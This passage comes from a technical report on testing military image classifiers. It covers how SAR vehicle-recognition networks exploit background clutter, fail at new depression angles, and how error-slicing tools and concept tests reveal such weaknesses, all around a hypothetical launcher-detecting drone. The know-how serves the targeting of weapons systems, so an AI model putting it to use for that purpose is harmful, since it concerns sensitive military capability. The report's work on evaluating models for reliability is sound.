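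The effect on the images is measurable, though. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated how much brighter each vehicle was than the ground around it:

signal-to-clutter ratio = 20 × log₁₀(average brightness of vehicle ÷ average brightness of clutter)

A vehicle four times as bright as its surroundings has a ratio of 12 decibels. The average ratio differed between vehicle types, and the pattern across the ten types was similar in the training and test images. A network could therefore use the brightness of the grass to narrow down the vehicle type, and doing so would raise its score on the standard test.

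### Warnings, heat maps and Shapley values

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the first warnings to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. They warned against assuming that such scores would hold in real conditions. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM heat maps to a network that was 97.6% accurate and found that it relied on clutter for 6 of the 10 vehicle types.

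By contrast, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, used heat maps from three explanation methods on a network trained on MSTAR and concluded that clutter played no role in its decisions. Both teams could be right about their own networks, since equally accurate networks can rely on different features. But the brightness of grass has no outline, so heat maps are as likely to miss it as they were to miss the blur in the X-ray tests.

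An earlier masking test, published in 2021 by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, gave stronger evidence. They took a trained network that was 98% accurate and blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the background clutter (grass) in every test image. Removing the clutter reduced accuracy to 33%, almost as large a drop as removing the vehicle, which reduced it to 27%.

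The results varied greatly by vehicle type. With shadow and clutter hidden, the network identified 99% of the anti-aircraft vehicles but 6% of the BTR-70 troop carriers. It identified 70% of the BTR-70s from the clutter alone. Results for each type are more useful to a tester than the average because they show which labels to distrust first.

But some of the errors may come from the black holes themselves, because the network had never trained on images with holes in them. It also labelled 97% of the trucks correctly from clutter alone, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may have defaulted to "truck" when its confidence was low. Without the trucks, the average accuracy on clutter alone falls from 23% to about 14%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Some of that small excess may come from the vehicles themselves, because radar pulses can bounce between a vehicle and the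 ground before they return, which puts traces of the vehicle into the area around it.

Li and colleagues put a number on the clutter's contribution. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, ran the network on all eight combinations, and calculated Shapley values. They filled the hidden regions with faint noise instead of black, which would have looked like shadow. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total, while accuracy on the standard test ranged from 93% to 98%. These are three of the eight:

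| Network | Clutter's share | Vehicle's share | Shadow's share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

The network with the highest test accuracy of the eight also made the most use of clutter, so a team choosing by accuracy would have picked it. For another network, the vehicle's contribution was negative for the four types that stood out least from the grass, so covering the vehicle helped the network identify them.

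To test the cause, the researchers dimmed or brightened the clutter at random so that every vehicle type had a signal-to-clutter ratio in the same narrow range. The clutter's share then fell, which confirms that the networks had been using its brightness. The largest networks still used clutter heavily. The researchers think those networks had memorised the texture of the grass, which stays intact when the brightness changes.

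Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* that calculating Shapley values by hiding regions one by one produces images unlike any real radar image, which can distort the shares. Even an accurate share can't predict how many vehicles the network would get wrong on different ground, so that had to be measured.

### Training on the background alone

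Shaya's study did so on MSTAR and on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger dataset. It has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology collected it partly because MSTAR had become too easy, and they listed the link between vehicle and background as one of MSTAR's faults.

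The main experiments used ConvNeXt-Small, an image network that had first trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya trained separate copies on four versions of the images and tested each copy on the same version:

- the whole image
- the background only, with a black square over the vehicle
- the vehicle only, with everything outside a square blacked out
- the mask's position only, a two-tone map of where the square was, with no radar data at all

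Each copy trained on images with the same holes, so the holes were familiar to it, whereas they may have been unfamiliar to the network in the 2021 test. The software also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, so hiding part of an image did not change the brightness of the rest. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, unfamiliar scenes |
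|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | Not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square was 96 pixels wide in a 128-pixel-wide image, which left a frame of grass 16 pixels thick. The network identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time from that frame alone. Accuracy was almost the same (74.9%) with a square 64 pixels wide, so the useful information was not just in the area next to the vehicle. This also makes it less likely that stray echoes from the vehicle, the harmless explanation, account for most of the score.

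ATRNet-STAR has the same problem despite its variety. With the vehicle hidden, the network scored 63.3%, about 25 times what it would be expected to score by guessing among 40 types.

The mask-position check rules out one way this figure could be misleading. In MSTAR every vehicle is in the centre of its image, but in ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are off-centre by varying amounts, and the black square covering each vehicle moves with it. If buses tended to sit further to the left than cars, a network could identify a bus from the square's position without using the ground at all. The tester would then blame the background for a fault in the test. Shaya therefore trained a network on the square's position alone. It scored 5.2%, which is twice the chance rate but far below 63.3%. The square was also the same size for every vehicle, because a square cut to fit would have revealed the vehicle's length.

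The squares are still rather crude. The typical ATRNet-STAR vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, while the square was 80 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of a "vehicle only" image was ground. At low angles, a long shadow can also extend beyond the square into the "background". Even a piece of shadow could help a network recognise the vehicle, since Heiligers and Huizing, who cut MSTAR images along the exact outlines, got 97.2% accuracy from the vehicle alone and 77.0% from the shadow alone. With exact outlines, though, a low vehicle-only score can mean that the cutting went wrong. In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained networks on simulated radar images and tested them on real ones. When software first isolated the vehicle and shadow, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%, probably because the software lost parts of vehicles that barely stood out from the ground.

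The information in the ATRNet-STAR background probably comes more from the way the data was split than from the type of scene. Woodland and bare soil contain only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, but a network that knew only the scene would still score just 3% or so. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (orientations of the radar wave), giving four images of the same vehicle on the same spot. The standard split randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to the test. If it treats the four as separate images, a test image has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of having at least one of the other three in the training set, and the network could then recognise the spot. Splitting neighbouring frames of a video between training and test has the same weakness.

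### Changing the scene

A high background-only score shows that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information, because such a network could rely on the vehicle alone. To find out, a tester has to change the background and check whether the network's predictions change.

ATRNet-STAR has an official split for testing recognition in unfamiliar scenes. Networks are trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested on the same types of vehicle in the city, the factory and the woodland. The whole-image network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but 22.8% in the unfamiliar ones. The network trained on the vehicle alone scored 30.8% in the unfamiliar scenes and did better than the whole-image network in all three. Removing the background therefore made recognition slightly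 worse in the training scenes but clearly better in new ones. The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, so what it had learned was almost useless in new scenes.

This confirms the shortcut but also shows that it explains only part of the drop. The vehicle-only network still fell by 64 percentage points, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points that the whole-image network had lost. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the new scenes. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and roadside trees cast radar shadows over vehicles, and how echoes from nearby trees can overlap them. A team that blamed the whole drop on the shortcut would spend money on a repair that leaves most of the loss in place.

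MSTAR has no comparable split, but researchers have pasted its vehicles onto different clutter. Shaya cites a 2023 study by Geng and colleagues in which swapping the test clutter reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%, well below 99%, even though the vehicles and angles were the same.

One might expect a network with more experience of radar to do better. SARATR-X had learned from about 180,000 radar images before anyone trained it to name vehicles. Its first task was to fill in hidden parts of those images. Shaya put it through the same tests:

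| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, whole image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| Unfamiliar scenes, whole image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| Unfamiliar scenes, vehicle only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate than ConvNeXt-Small in every training run. The two networks scored practically the same on whole images, so a buyer comparing only those scores would have missed this difference. Shaya suggests that training to fill in radar images may have made SARATR-X good at modelling terrain, but did not test this. It is less clear which network does better in unfamiliar scenes. Liu and colleagues got the opposite result to Shaya's, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for a ConvNeXt network, so the ranking seems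 to depend on how each team trained them. Neither team got an acceptable score from either network.

### A failure that heat maps would have missed

The study's second set of experiments concerns the radar's depression angle, one of the things that changed in the Air Force's targeting experiment. Shaya trained networks on images from some of the four available angles and tested them on the others. Every network got the same amount of data, 230 images of each vehicle type, so that any difference came from the choice of angles. These are the results for networks trained at a single angle:

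| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

These networks scored between 83% and 89% at the angles they had trained on. Over all combinations of angles, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Accuracy varied a lot around these averages. A 15-degree gap lowered it much less between 30 and 45 degrees, where the network still got about 71% right, than between 45 and 60.

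Adding training angles helped only when they were closer to the test angle. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees. Adding images from 60 degrees raised the score only to 71.3%, and adding images from 15 degrees instead cut it to 63.9%, because they replaced more useful images. The result might be different with a larger training set, but more data at a single angle doesn't seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues trained a network on nearly three times as many images at 15 degrees, and its score still fell to 63%, 45% and 21% at the three steeper angles.

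Neither heat maps of the available images nor a background mask would have revealed this failure. Suppose a team has images only from 15 degrees, and its maps show all the heat on the vehicle. The maps could be perfectly faithful, and the network could be using the vehicle's own bright points and shadow, as the team hoped. But at 60 degrees those points move and the shadow nearly disappears, so they no longer help the network identify the vehicle, and no image from 15 degrees would show this. To find the risk, a tester needs a list of the angles in the training data, a list of the angles the mission requires, and some test images from the required angles that the training data lacks.

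Gaps in the training images do more harm when they affect only some vehicles. Armed forces often have plenty of images of common vehicles from many angles but few of rare enemy vehicles. Shaya imitated this by training networks on 30 vehicle types at two angles and another 10 types at only one of them, then testing all 40 at the angle the 10 lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks correctly identified 9.0% of the test images of those 10 types, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at the tested angle. The networks labeled nearly 90% of the images of the 10 types as one of the other 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. They had apparently learned to classify any vehicle at that angle as one of the 30 types they were trained on there.

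An overall score would hide most of this. The 30 well-covered types scored 68.6% at the same angle, so the average over all 40 was about 54%, which looks mediocre rather than dangerous. An analyst would see the name of a known vehicle and couldn't tell from the label that the library had a gap. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, though the published figures are counts of labels and don't include confidence scores.

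### Using the procedure on another system

These results come from public data, and the newer set contains only civilian vehicles. Shaya tested two large networks and one small one, trained each in only one way, and used only the brightness of the radar images, although the raw data contains more information. A military program with better data might have a smaller problem or a different one. These figures can't replace a test of its own system, but the program can reuse the procedure.

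The team uses a coincidence in the data or a pattern in the heat maps to identify a shortcut the model might be using, and writes it down. For the drone, the suspected shortcut is the desert ground around the launchers.

The team trains one copy of the model on pictures with the vehicle hidden and another on pictures with only the vehicle visible. With three training runs for each copy and two days per run, this takes 12 days on one computer. The team should use the same size mask in every picture and, unless all the vehicles are centred, also run the mask-position check. A team that can't retrain the model can instead mask the pictures it gives to the finished model, as Belloni and colleagues did. It should then repeat the test with a different fill for the masked area and look at each vehicle category separately, in case the model defaults to one category.

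**Changing the scene.** The team tests the original model on pictures of the same kinds of vehicle, taken from the same height and angle, on ground that was not in its training data. They should start with open ground, because a failure in forest could mean either that the model relied on the desert background or that trees hid the launcher. If no such pictures exist, the team can paste launchers onto new backgrounds, and preferably paste some back onto desert to check that the pasting itself doesn't cause errors.

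The team should compare the model's accuracy with chance, which is 2.5% for 40 equally common types but much higher when one answer dominates. In the drone's data, 46,000 of the 50,000 pictures show no launcher, so a model that never reports one is right 92% of the time. The team should instead measure accuracy separately for launchers and for everything else, then average the two. Any model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure.

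The results of the masking and the change of scene have to be read together:

| Background only | On new ground | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Whole pictures hold up | No sign of a background shortcut |
| Well above chance | Whole pictures hold up | The background gives away the answer, but the model doesn't depend on it there |
| Well above chance | Whole pictures fall, vehicle-only pictures hold up | A harmful shortcut |
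| Well above chance | Both fall, whole pictures further | A shortcut and a second problem, such as hidden vehicles |
| Near chance | Both fall | Another cause, such as a new angle or sensor |

ATRNet-STAR belongs in the fourth row. To decide which row the drone's classifier belongs in, the team needs to test it on enough launchers to distinguish a real drop in detection rate from chance. If the classifier finds 90 of 100 launchers on desert and 80 of another 100 on new ground, the ten-point difference is only about twice its standard error, which is roughly the minimum that would count as evidence. Pasting the same 100 launchers onto both kinds of ground would give a more precise answer, because differences between the launchers would cancel out.

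## Grouping errors to find the conditions in which a model fails

The radar researchers knew what to test because they had suspected the grass for years, but testers of a new system may not suspect anything yet. A heat map of one picture can't show them what hundreds of errors have in common. If the drone's classifier gets 1,000 test pictures wrong, a tester who spends three minutes on each heat map would need 50 hours to look at them all, and would still have to notice that pictures 12 and 700 both have the sun low behind the vehicle.

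Software can do some of this sorting. It divides the test pictures into sets with similar content, and the sets on which the model does unusually badly are the error groups. It can also suggest a few words to describe each group, such as "snow, side view", so the tester starts with a short list of conditions to check.

### How the grouping works

The software sorts pictures by content using a vision-language model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures. The model turns each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. It also turns text into embeddings, so the embedding of a picture of a truck in snow is close to that of the phrase "truck in snow".

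Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO tried this approach on military vehicles. The method of Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, has five steps:

1. Run the model under test on labelled images and record which answers are right.
2. Turn each image into an embedding.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the image's class, such as "tank".
4. Compress the result to ten numbers per image and cluster the images, leaving out any that don't clearly belong to a cluster.
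5. Show ten images from each cluster to a second AI model, which describes in up to five words what they share that might cause mistakes.

The tester then calculates the model's accuracy in each cluster. The third step, subtracting the class average, is needed because an embedding mostly reflects the largest object in the picture, so the clusters might otherwise just separate tanks from trucks. This step assumes that an embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the surroundings. If a class appears in many different surroundings, they average out, so the class average mostly represents the object and subtracting it leaves mainly the surroundings.

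TNO adapted the method from Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed to embed, group and describe images automatically. Domino also uses the model's mistakes to form the groups. It looks for groups in which the images fit well on this measure:

fit = size of group × closeness of embedding × (share of group with the same true label × share with the same model answer)^γ

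A larger γ produces groups that are more uniform in their errors but less similar in appearance. Domino then picks the closest phrase for each group from a list of thousands.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew which group the model handled badly. Domino identified the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in about 35% of the cases with ordinary photographs. It did worse when the cause of the errors was a shortcut, and sorting the photographs by their true label and the model's answer then worked better than Domino's clustering. A team that suspects a shortcut should start with that sorting, which takes minutes.

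Domino needs only the model's outputs, so a team can use it without getting the model's parameters from the developer. Its creators warn that such tools could give a false sense of security, because a model may fail on groups that the tool misses.

### Tagging the images first

Researchers can also reverse the TNO order by first tagging every image with its conditions and then searching for combinations of tags on which the model does badly. They call this tag-then-slice, and the TNO order slice-then-tag. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to propose tags for the object, the background and the whole image, such as "background clutter: high". The tags give each group a clear definition, whereas clusters of embeddings can mix several ideas, and their automatic descriptions are sometimes nonsense, such as "a photo of setup by banana".

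The search can produce far too many groups. Chen and colleagues ignored tag combinations with fewer than ten images and still reported 4,808 error groups for one object detector and 1,086 for a model that had to recognise five kinds of bear. Many of these overlap, and some are probably due to chance. They flagged a group if the model did at least 20 percentage points worse on it than overall. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a random set of ten images has about a 7% chance of containing at least three errors, which is enough to be flagged. Ten attributes with four possible tags each make 7,680 three-tag combinations. With ten images in each, about 540 would be flagged by chance.

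Safety experts can shorten the search by choosing the tags in advance. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the drone, these would be the snow, trees, nets and decoys on the team's list of test conditions. Each weak group then matches a condition that the developer can address, for instance by collecting more pictures of vehicles under nets. However, this method will miss weaknesses tied to conditions that nobody listed.

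Wrong tags also distort the results. Suppose the classifier errs on 40% of pictures with snow and 5% of the rest, and only 60% of the pictures tagged "snow" really show snow. The error rate for that tag will be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%, which makes snow look much less harmful than it is. Gannamaneni and colleagues show how to correct this:

true rate = [a × q − b × (1 − p)] ÷ (p + q − 1)

Here a is the error rate on pictures with the tag and b the error rate on pictures without it, while p and q are the shares of each group that the software tagged correctly. If 95% of the untagged pictures have no snow, b is 6.75%, and the formula gives (26% × 0.95 − 6.75% × 0.4) ÷ 0.55 = 40%. The team can estimate p and q by checking a few hundred tags by hand. The formula assumes that the tagging software and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, but the researchers found that this isn't always true.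 A vehicle that is small, dark or half hidden may well cause both to make mistakes.

### What TNO found on dogs and military vehicles

TNO first tested the method on photographs of dogs, because vision-language models are trained on many of them. A classifier for 93 breeds correctly identified the breed in 90% of 887 test photographs. The method produced nine groups, including dogs in snow, puppies, dogs lying on furniture and dogs at shows. The researchers checked the leading words of most descriptions by hand and found that they fitted between 79% and 100% of the images in a group. The classifier was 94% accurate on dogs in snow and 96% accurate on dogs on grass. Its lowest accuracy was 71%, on a group of 14 photographs whose description mentioned cluttered backgrounds, low resolution or blur, and varied lighting.

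However, the method left 469 of the photographs (53%) ungrouped. Based on the published accuracies, these included about 42 of the classifier's roughly 84 errors, while the worst group contained only four. A tester who investigated every group would therefore still miss about half of the errors.

The researchers then damaged every photograph with artificial snow, rain, motion blur, a single blacked-out strip or several black bars, at strengths from 20% to 80%. Accuracy fell from 90% to 38%. This time the method grouped every image, and the types of damage fell into three groups: snow with rain, blur with the single strip, and the bars almost by themselves. The descriptions mostly fitted, though one included "indoor", which wasn't true of the group as a whole.

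This shows that the method can identify image damage as well as scenery. But every photograph was damaged, so the test didn't show whether the method can separate a few bad images from many good ones. The severity of the damage also didn't affect the grouping, so if the classifier worked in light snow but failed in heavy snow, the group's average would hide the difference. A team that already suspects that snow causes errors would learn more from tools that degrade images step by step.

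The military test used 289 pictures of vehicles, cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The method produced six groups:

| Accuracy | Images | Start of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 57 | silhouette, color, angle |
| 79% | 61 | snow-covered background, armored vehicles |
| 82% | 34 | angle, lighting, color |
| 84% | 50 | road, forest, frontal |
| 100% | 26 | viewpoint, background, lighting |
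| 100% | 15 | viewpoint, snow, low-contrast |
| 89% | 46 | (ungrouped) |

The groups largely matched the three videos. The worst group came almost entirely from the second video, which was of poor quality and on which the classifier was only 45% accurate. A tester could have found this by calculating the accuracy for each video. The group's description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", didn't mention the poor quality. Most of these words name a property without its value, so a tester can't tell, for example, whether the lighting was dim or bright. Asking the describing model for values, such as "dim light", might help.

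The researchers also combined the Ukrainian pictures with two other military datasets, for a total of 2,197 images. They got 22 groups, most of which contained images from only one dataset. Terms such as "low resolution" and "occluded" recurred in the descriptions.

### Why the method did worse on military images

Alblas and colleagues suggest two reasons, but can't say how much each contributes. Vision-language models were trained on far fewer images of military vehicles than of dogs, so their embeddings of the vehicles may be less reliable. The vehicles' surroundings also vary less, so they remain in the class average, and subtracting that average can remove some of the information the tester needs.

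The drone's training data shows how this could happen. Suppose one number in the embedding measures desert, and is 10 for desert pictures and 0 for the rest. Of the 4,000 launcher pictures, 3,700 show desert, so their average is 9.25. Of the 46,000 others, 9,200 show desert, so their average is 2. Subtracting the averages gives:

| | Desert | Other ground |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 0.75 | −9.25 |
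| No launcher | 8 | −2 |

On this measure, pictures of launchers in desert are now closer to pictures of other ground without launchers (2.75 apart) than to desert pictures without launchers (7.25 apart). The software would probably not group the desert pictures together, although desert is the suspected shortcut. If the team calculated each class's average from equal numbers of desert and non-desert pictures, both averages would be 5, and all desert pictures would get the same value. The team can do this only for conditions it has recorded. For video, Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting the average of each video instead of each class.

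The silhouette score, the usual measure of cluster quality, did not reveal the problem. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart. It was 0.83 for the Ukrainian pictures and 0.67 for the undamaged dogs, even though the Ukrainian clusters were less useful.

The study is also limited because only one dataset came from real operations and the researchers themselves judged how useful the groups were. On the Ukrainian pictures, they used the same vision-language model as both the classifier under test and the source of the embeddings, so a detail the model can't detect could cause errors and also be missing from the groups. They conclude that such methods can't yet automate testing but could help analysts decide what to investigate first. If a military team's pictures are secret, it would also need to run the model that describes the pictures on its own computers.

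### Small groups and chance

The worst group of dogs had 4 errors in 14 photographs. If the true error rate for such photographs were 10%, about the same as for the whole test, the chance of at least 4 errors would be

1 − (0.9¹⁴ + 14 × 0.1 × 0.9¹³ + 91 × 0.1² × 0.9¹² + 364 × 0.1³ × 0.9¹¹) ≈ 4.4%

This result could easily be bad luck. It would be fairly good evidence of a weakness if there had been only one group, but there were nine, and a tester naturally looks at the worst. If all nine had 14 photographs, the chance that at least one would have 4 or more errors is 1 − 0.956⁹, or about one in three. This is only a rough guide, because the other eight groups were larger.

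The team could test whether the weakness is real by collecting 50 more blurry photographs with cluttered backgrounds and deciding beforehand that ten or more errors will confirm it. If the true error rate is 10%, the classifier has about a 2% chance of making that many errors. If the rate is 29%, as in the original group, the chance is over 90%.

Chance is unlikely to explain 32 errors in the 57 pictures from Ukraine if the pictures are independent, but frames from one video may show the same few vehicles repeatedly. The team should therefore confirm a group like this with videos from other flights.

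Before collecting more data, the team can use the existing data to estimate how high the worst group's error rate would be by chance. It keeps the groups fixed, shuffles the "right" and "wrong" marks among the images, and records the highest error rate of any group. After several thousand shuffles, it can see how often chance produces an error rate at least as high as the real one. Domino uses the errors to form its groups, so it would have to regroup the images after every shuffle.

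*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) compared tests of this kind on a language model's errors. The paper's procedure shuffles the properties of the examples instead of the errors, then checks any pattern on separate examples. It confirmed the same six patterns as a standard statistical correction but raised more false alarms when there was no real pattern to find, so a team has little reason to prefer it. Small samples also hide real weaknesses. With 160 examples, the procedure confirmed a true difference of 10 percentage points only about 3% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 points for that rate to reach 80%. A group that does not pass such a test may therefore still be a real failure point.

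Once the team has confirmed a group of errors, it should report the model's performance for each condition. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of systems that search for missing people from the air, recommends giving both precision and recall for each condition, because glare causes false alarms as well as missed people.

### Whether the groups help people

Even a group of errors that isn't due to chance can mislead a tester. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of images from an object recognition test. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were errors picked at random. For each set, the students described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then found other images that matched the description, and counted the description as correct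 if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was clearly better than random errors. Surprisingly, students' descriptions were no more accurate when the images in a group had more in common. When at least 15 of the 20 images displayed matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the groups from the two methods.

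This is probably because these methods favour images that the model got wrong. Suppose the drone's test set has 200 pictures of trucks under trees, and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong. The software might produce a group with just those 20. A tester would see trees in every picture and conclude that the classifier fails on trucks under trees, although it gets 90% of such pictures right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) gives the same warning. To avoid this mistake, testers can find all the pictures that match the description, including those the model got right, and measure accuracy on the complete set. TNO's method is less prone to this problem because it ignores the errors when it forms the groups.

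Johnson and colleagues also showed each group to three students, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups. A team could make use of these differences by asking several testers to describe each group separately and then checking every description.

Some tools let people search for failures interactively. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports that, in a trial with 40 participants, people found testing easier when the software suggested topics and further images. The participants had a background in machine learning, so the results may not carry over to military image analysts.

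### Newer methods

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write possible failure conditions as phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It uses phrases because a simple tag can record that a bicycle is partly hidden but not that a person is hiding it. A vision-language model scores how well each object matches the phrase, and the software keeps the phrase only if errors become more common as the score rises.

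On a benchmark of known failures in object detectors, the method produced 102 conditions. Of these, 74% were relevant to a known failure, and together they covered 90% of the known failures. HiBug2 produced 3,666 groups, of which 36% were relevant, and covered 71% of the known failures. A tester could plausibly check 102 conditions by hand, but hardly 3,666 groups. However, the benchmark was easier than real testing because its creators had removed all errors outside the known failures, which left few chance patterns to mislead the software.

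*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) objects that most descriptions of error groups come from a separate AI model and may be unrelated to why the tested model failed. For example, Domino's explanation for one group of misclassified women was "man". The paper's own method works only on models that first predict named properties, such as a bird's size, and then base their answers on those properties.

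In one group, such a model had mistaken land birds for water birds, and the method traced these errors mainly to wrong predictions of the birds' size. Water in the background couldn't explain the errors by itself, since the model got about 80% of land birds on water right. To use this method, the drone's developer would have to train a model of this type and label the properties in its training pictures.

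None of these methods can reveal a weakness in a condition that the test images barely include. If the drone's test set has no pictures taken at dusk, there will be no dusk group. *AutoODD* (2025) tries to fill such gaps with a language model that chooses a combination of weather, time of day and background, generates an image to match, and runs an aircraft detector on it. After the detector failed in heavy rain and fog, the model chose an industrial area at twilight in heavy rain, and the detector failed again. The detector could also have failed because the generated image looked artificial, so the team would still need some real pictures taken in the rain at twilight.

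## Looking inside an image model for learned concepts and planted triggers

Testers can run masking tests and group errors using only the model's answers. If the contract also gives them the model's weights, they can examine the steps between the picture and the answer. Each layer of the network turns the picture into a list of numbers called activations, one for each of the layer's small computing units, or neurons. Testers can read these activations, calculate how the final score depends on them, and use software to search for inputs that produce a particular answer. This lets them check whether the drone's classifier uses a concept such as snow or a road, and whether it carries a planted trigger.

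### Testing for a concept

A heat map covers only one picture, so a tester has to study many heat maps to learn how the model treats launchers in general. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which gives a single number for a whole category.

To test the suspicion about desert ground, the team collects perhaps 50 pictures of empty desert and 50 random pictures. It runs them all through the classifier and records the activations in one layer. It then fits a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the desert side, is the concept's direction, v. For each launcher picture, the team calculates how fast the launcher score rises as the activations move in that direction:

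sensitivity = gradient of the launcher score with respect to the activations · v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The TCAV score is the share of launcher pictures with a positive sensitivity.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). Five launcher pictures might give these results:

| Picture | Gradient, neuron 1 | Gradient, neuron 2 | Sensitivity |
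|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 1.0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. In most of these pictures, making the activations more desert-like would raise the launcher score.

Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even if it means nothing to the model. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5:

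t = (average score − 0.5) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores ÷ √number of runs)

With ten runs, an average of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.10, t is 0.28 ÷ 0.0316, or 8.9. That is far above the threshold of about 2.7 for significance at the 5% level after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. If the concept "dirty lens" had an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.30, t would be only 1.3, and the team should disregard the result. With 500 runs, even an average of 0.52 could pass the test, so the team should also consider the size of the score.

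To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always right for some networks and often wrong for others. They then removed the captions to see which networks still recognised the objects, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people looked at heat maps of the same networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

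The method can also help an expert diagnose a known error. A model that graded eye disease often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. TCAV showed that its "mild" grade depended on a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. An experienced imagery analyst could look for similar mistakes in the drone's classifier, such as a "launcher" label that depends on a feature found mainly on cranes.

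Collecting example pictures takes time, so *TextCAVs* (2024) uses words instead. It trains a simple conversion from a vision-language model's embeddings to the activations of the model under test. A tester can then type "tyre tracks" and get a direction for that concept.

A TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as much as one of 5. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that this can make the score vary widely. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that a concept's direction can have different effects in different layers, depend on where the concept appears in the picture, or partly represent another concept. For instance, if most of the desert examples contain tyre tracks, the "desert" direction will partly represent tracks. The team should test several layers and include some desert pictures without tracks.

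A more basic limitation is that TCAV tests only the concepts the tester chooses. This fits the trial by Adebayo and colleagues, in which a concept test worked best for people who already suspected a shortcut.

### Naming what the model has learned

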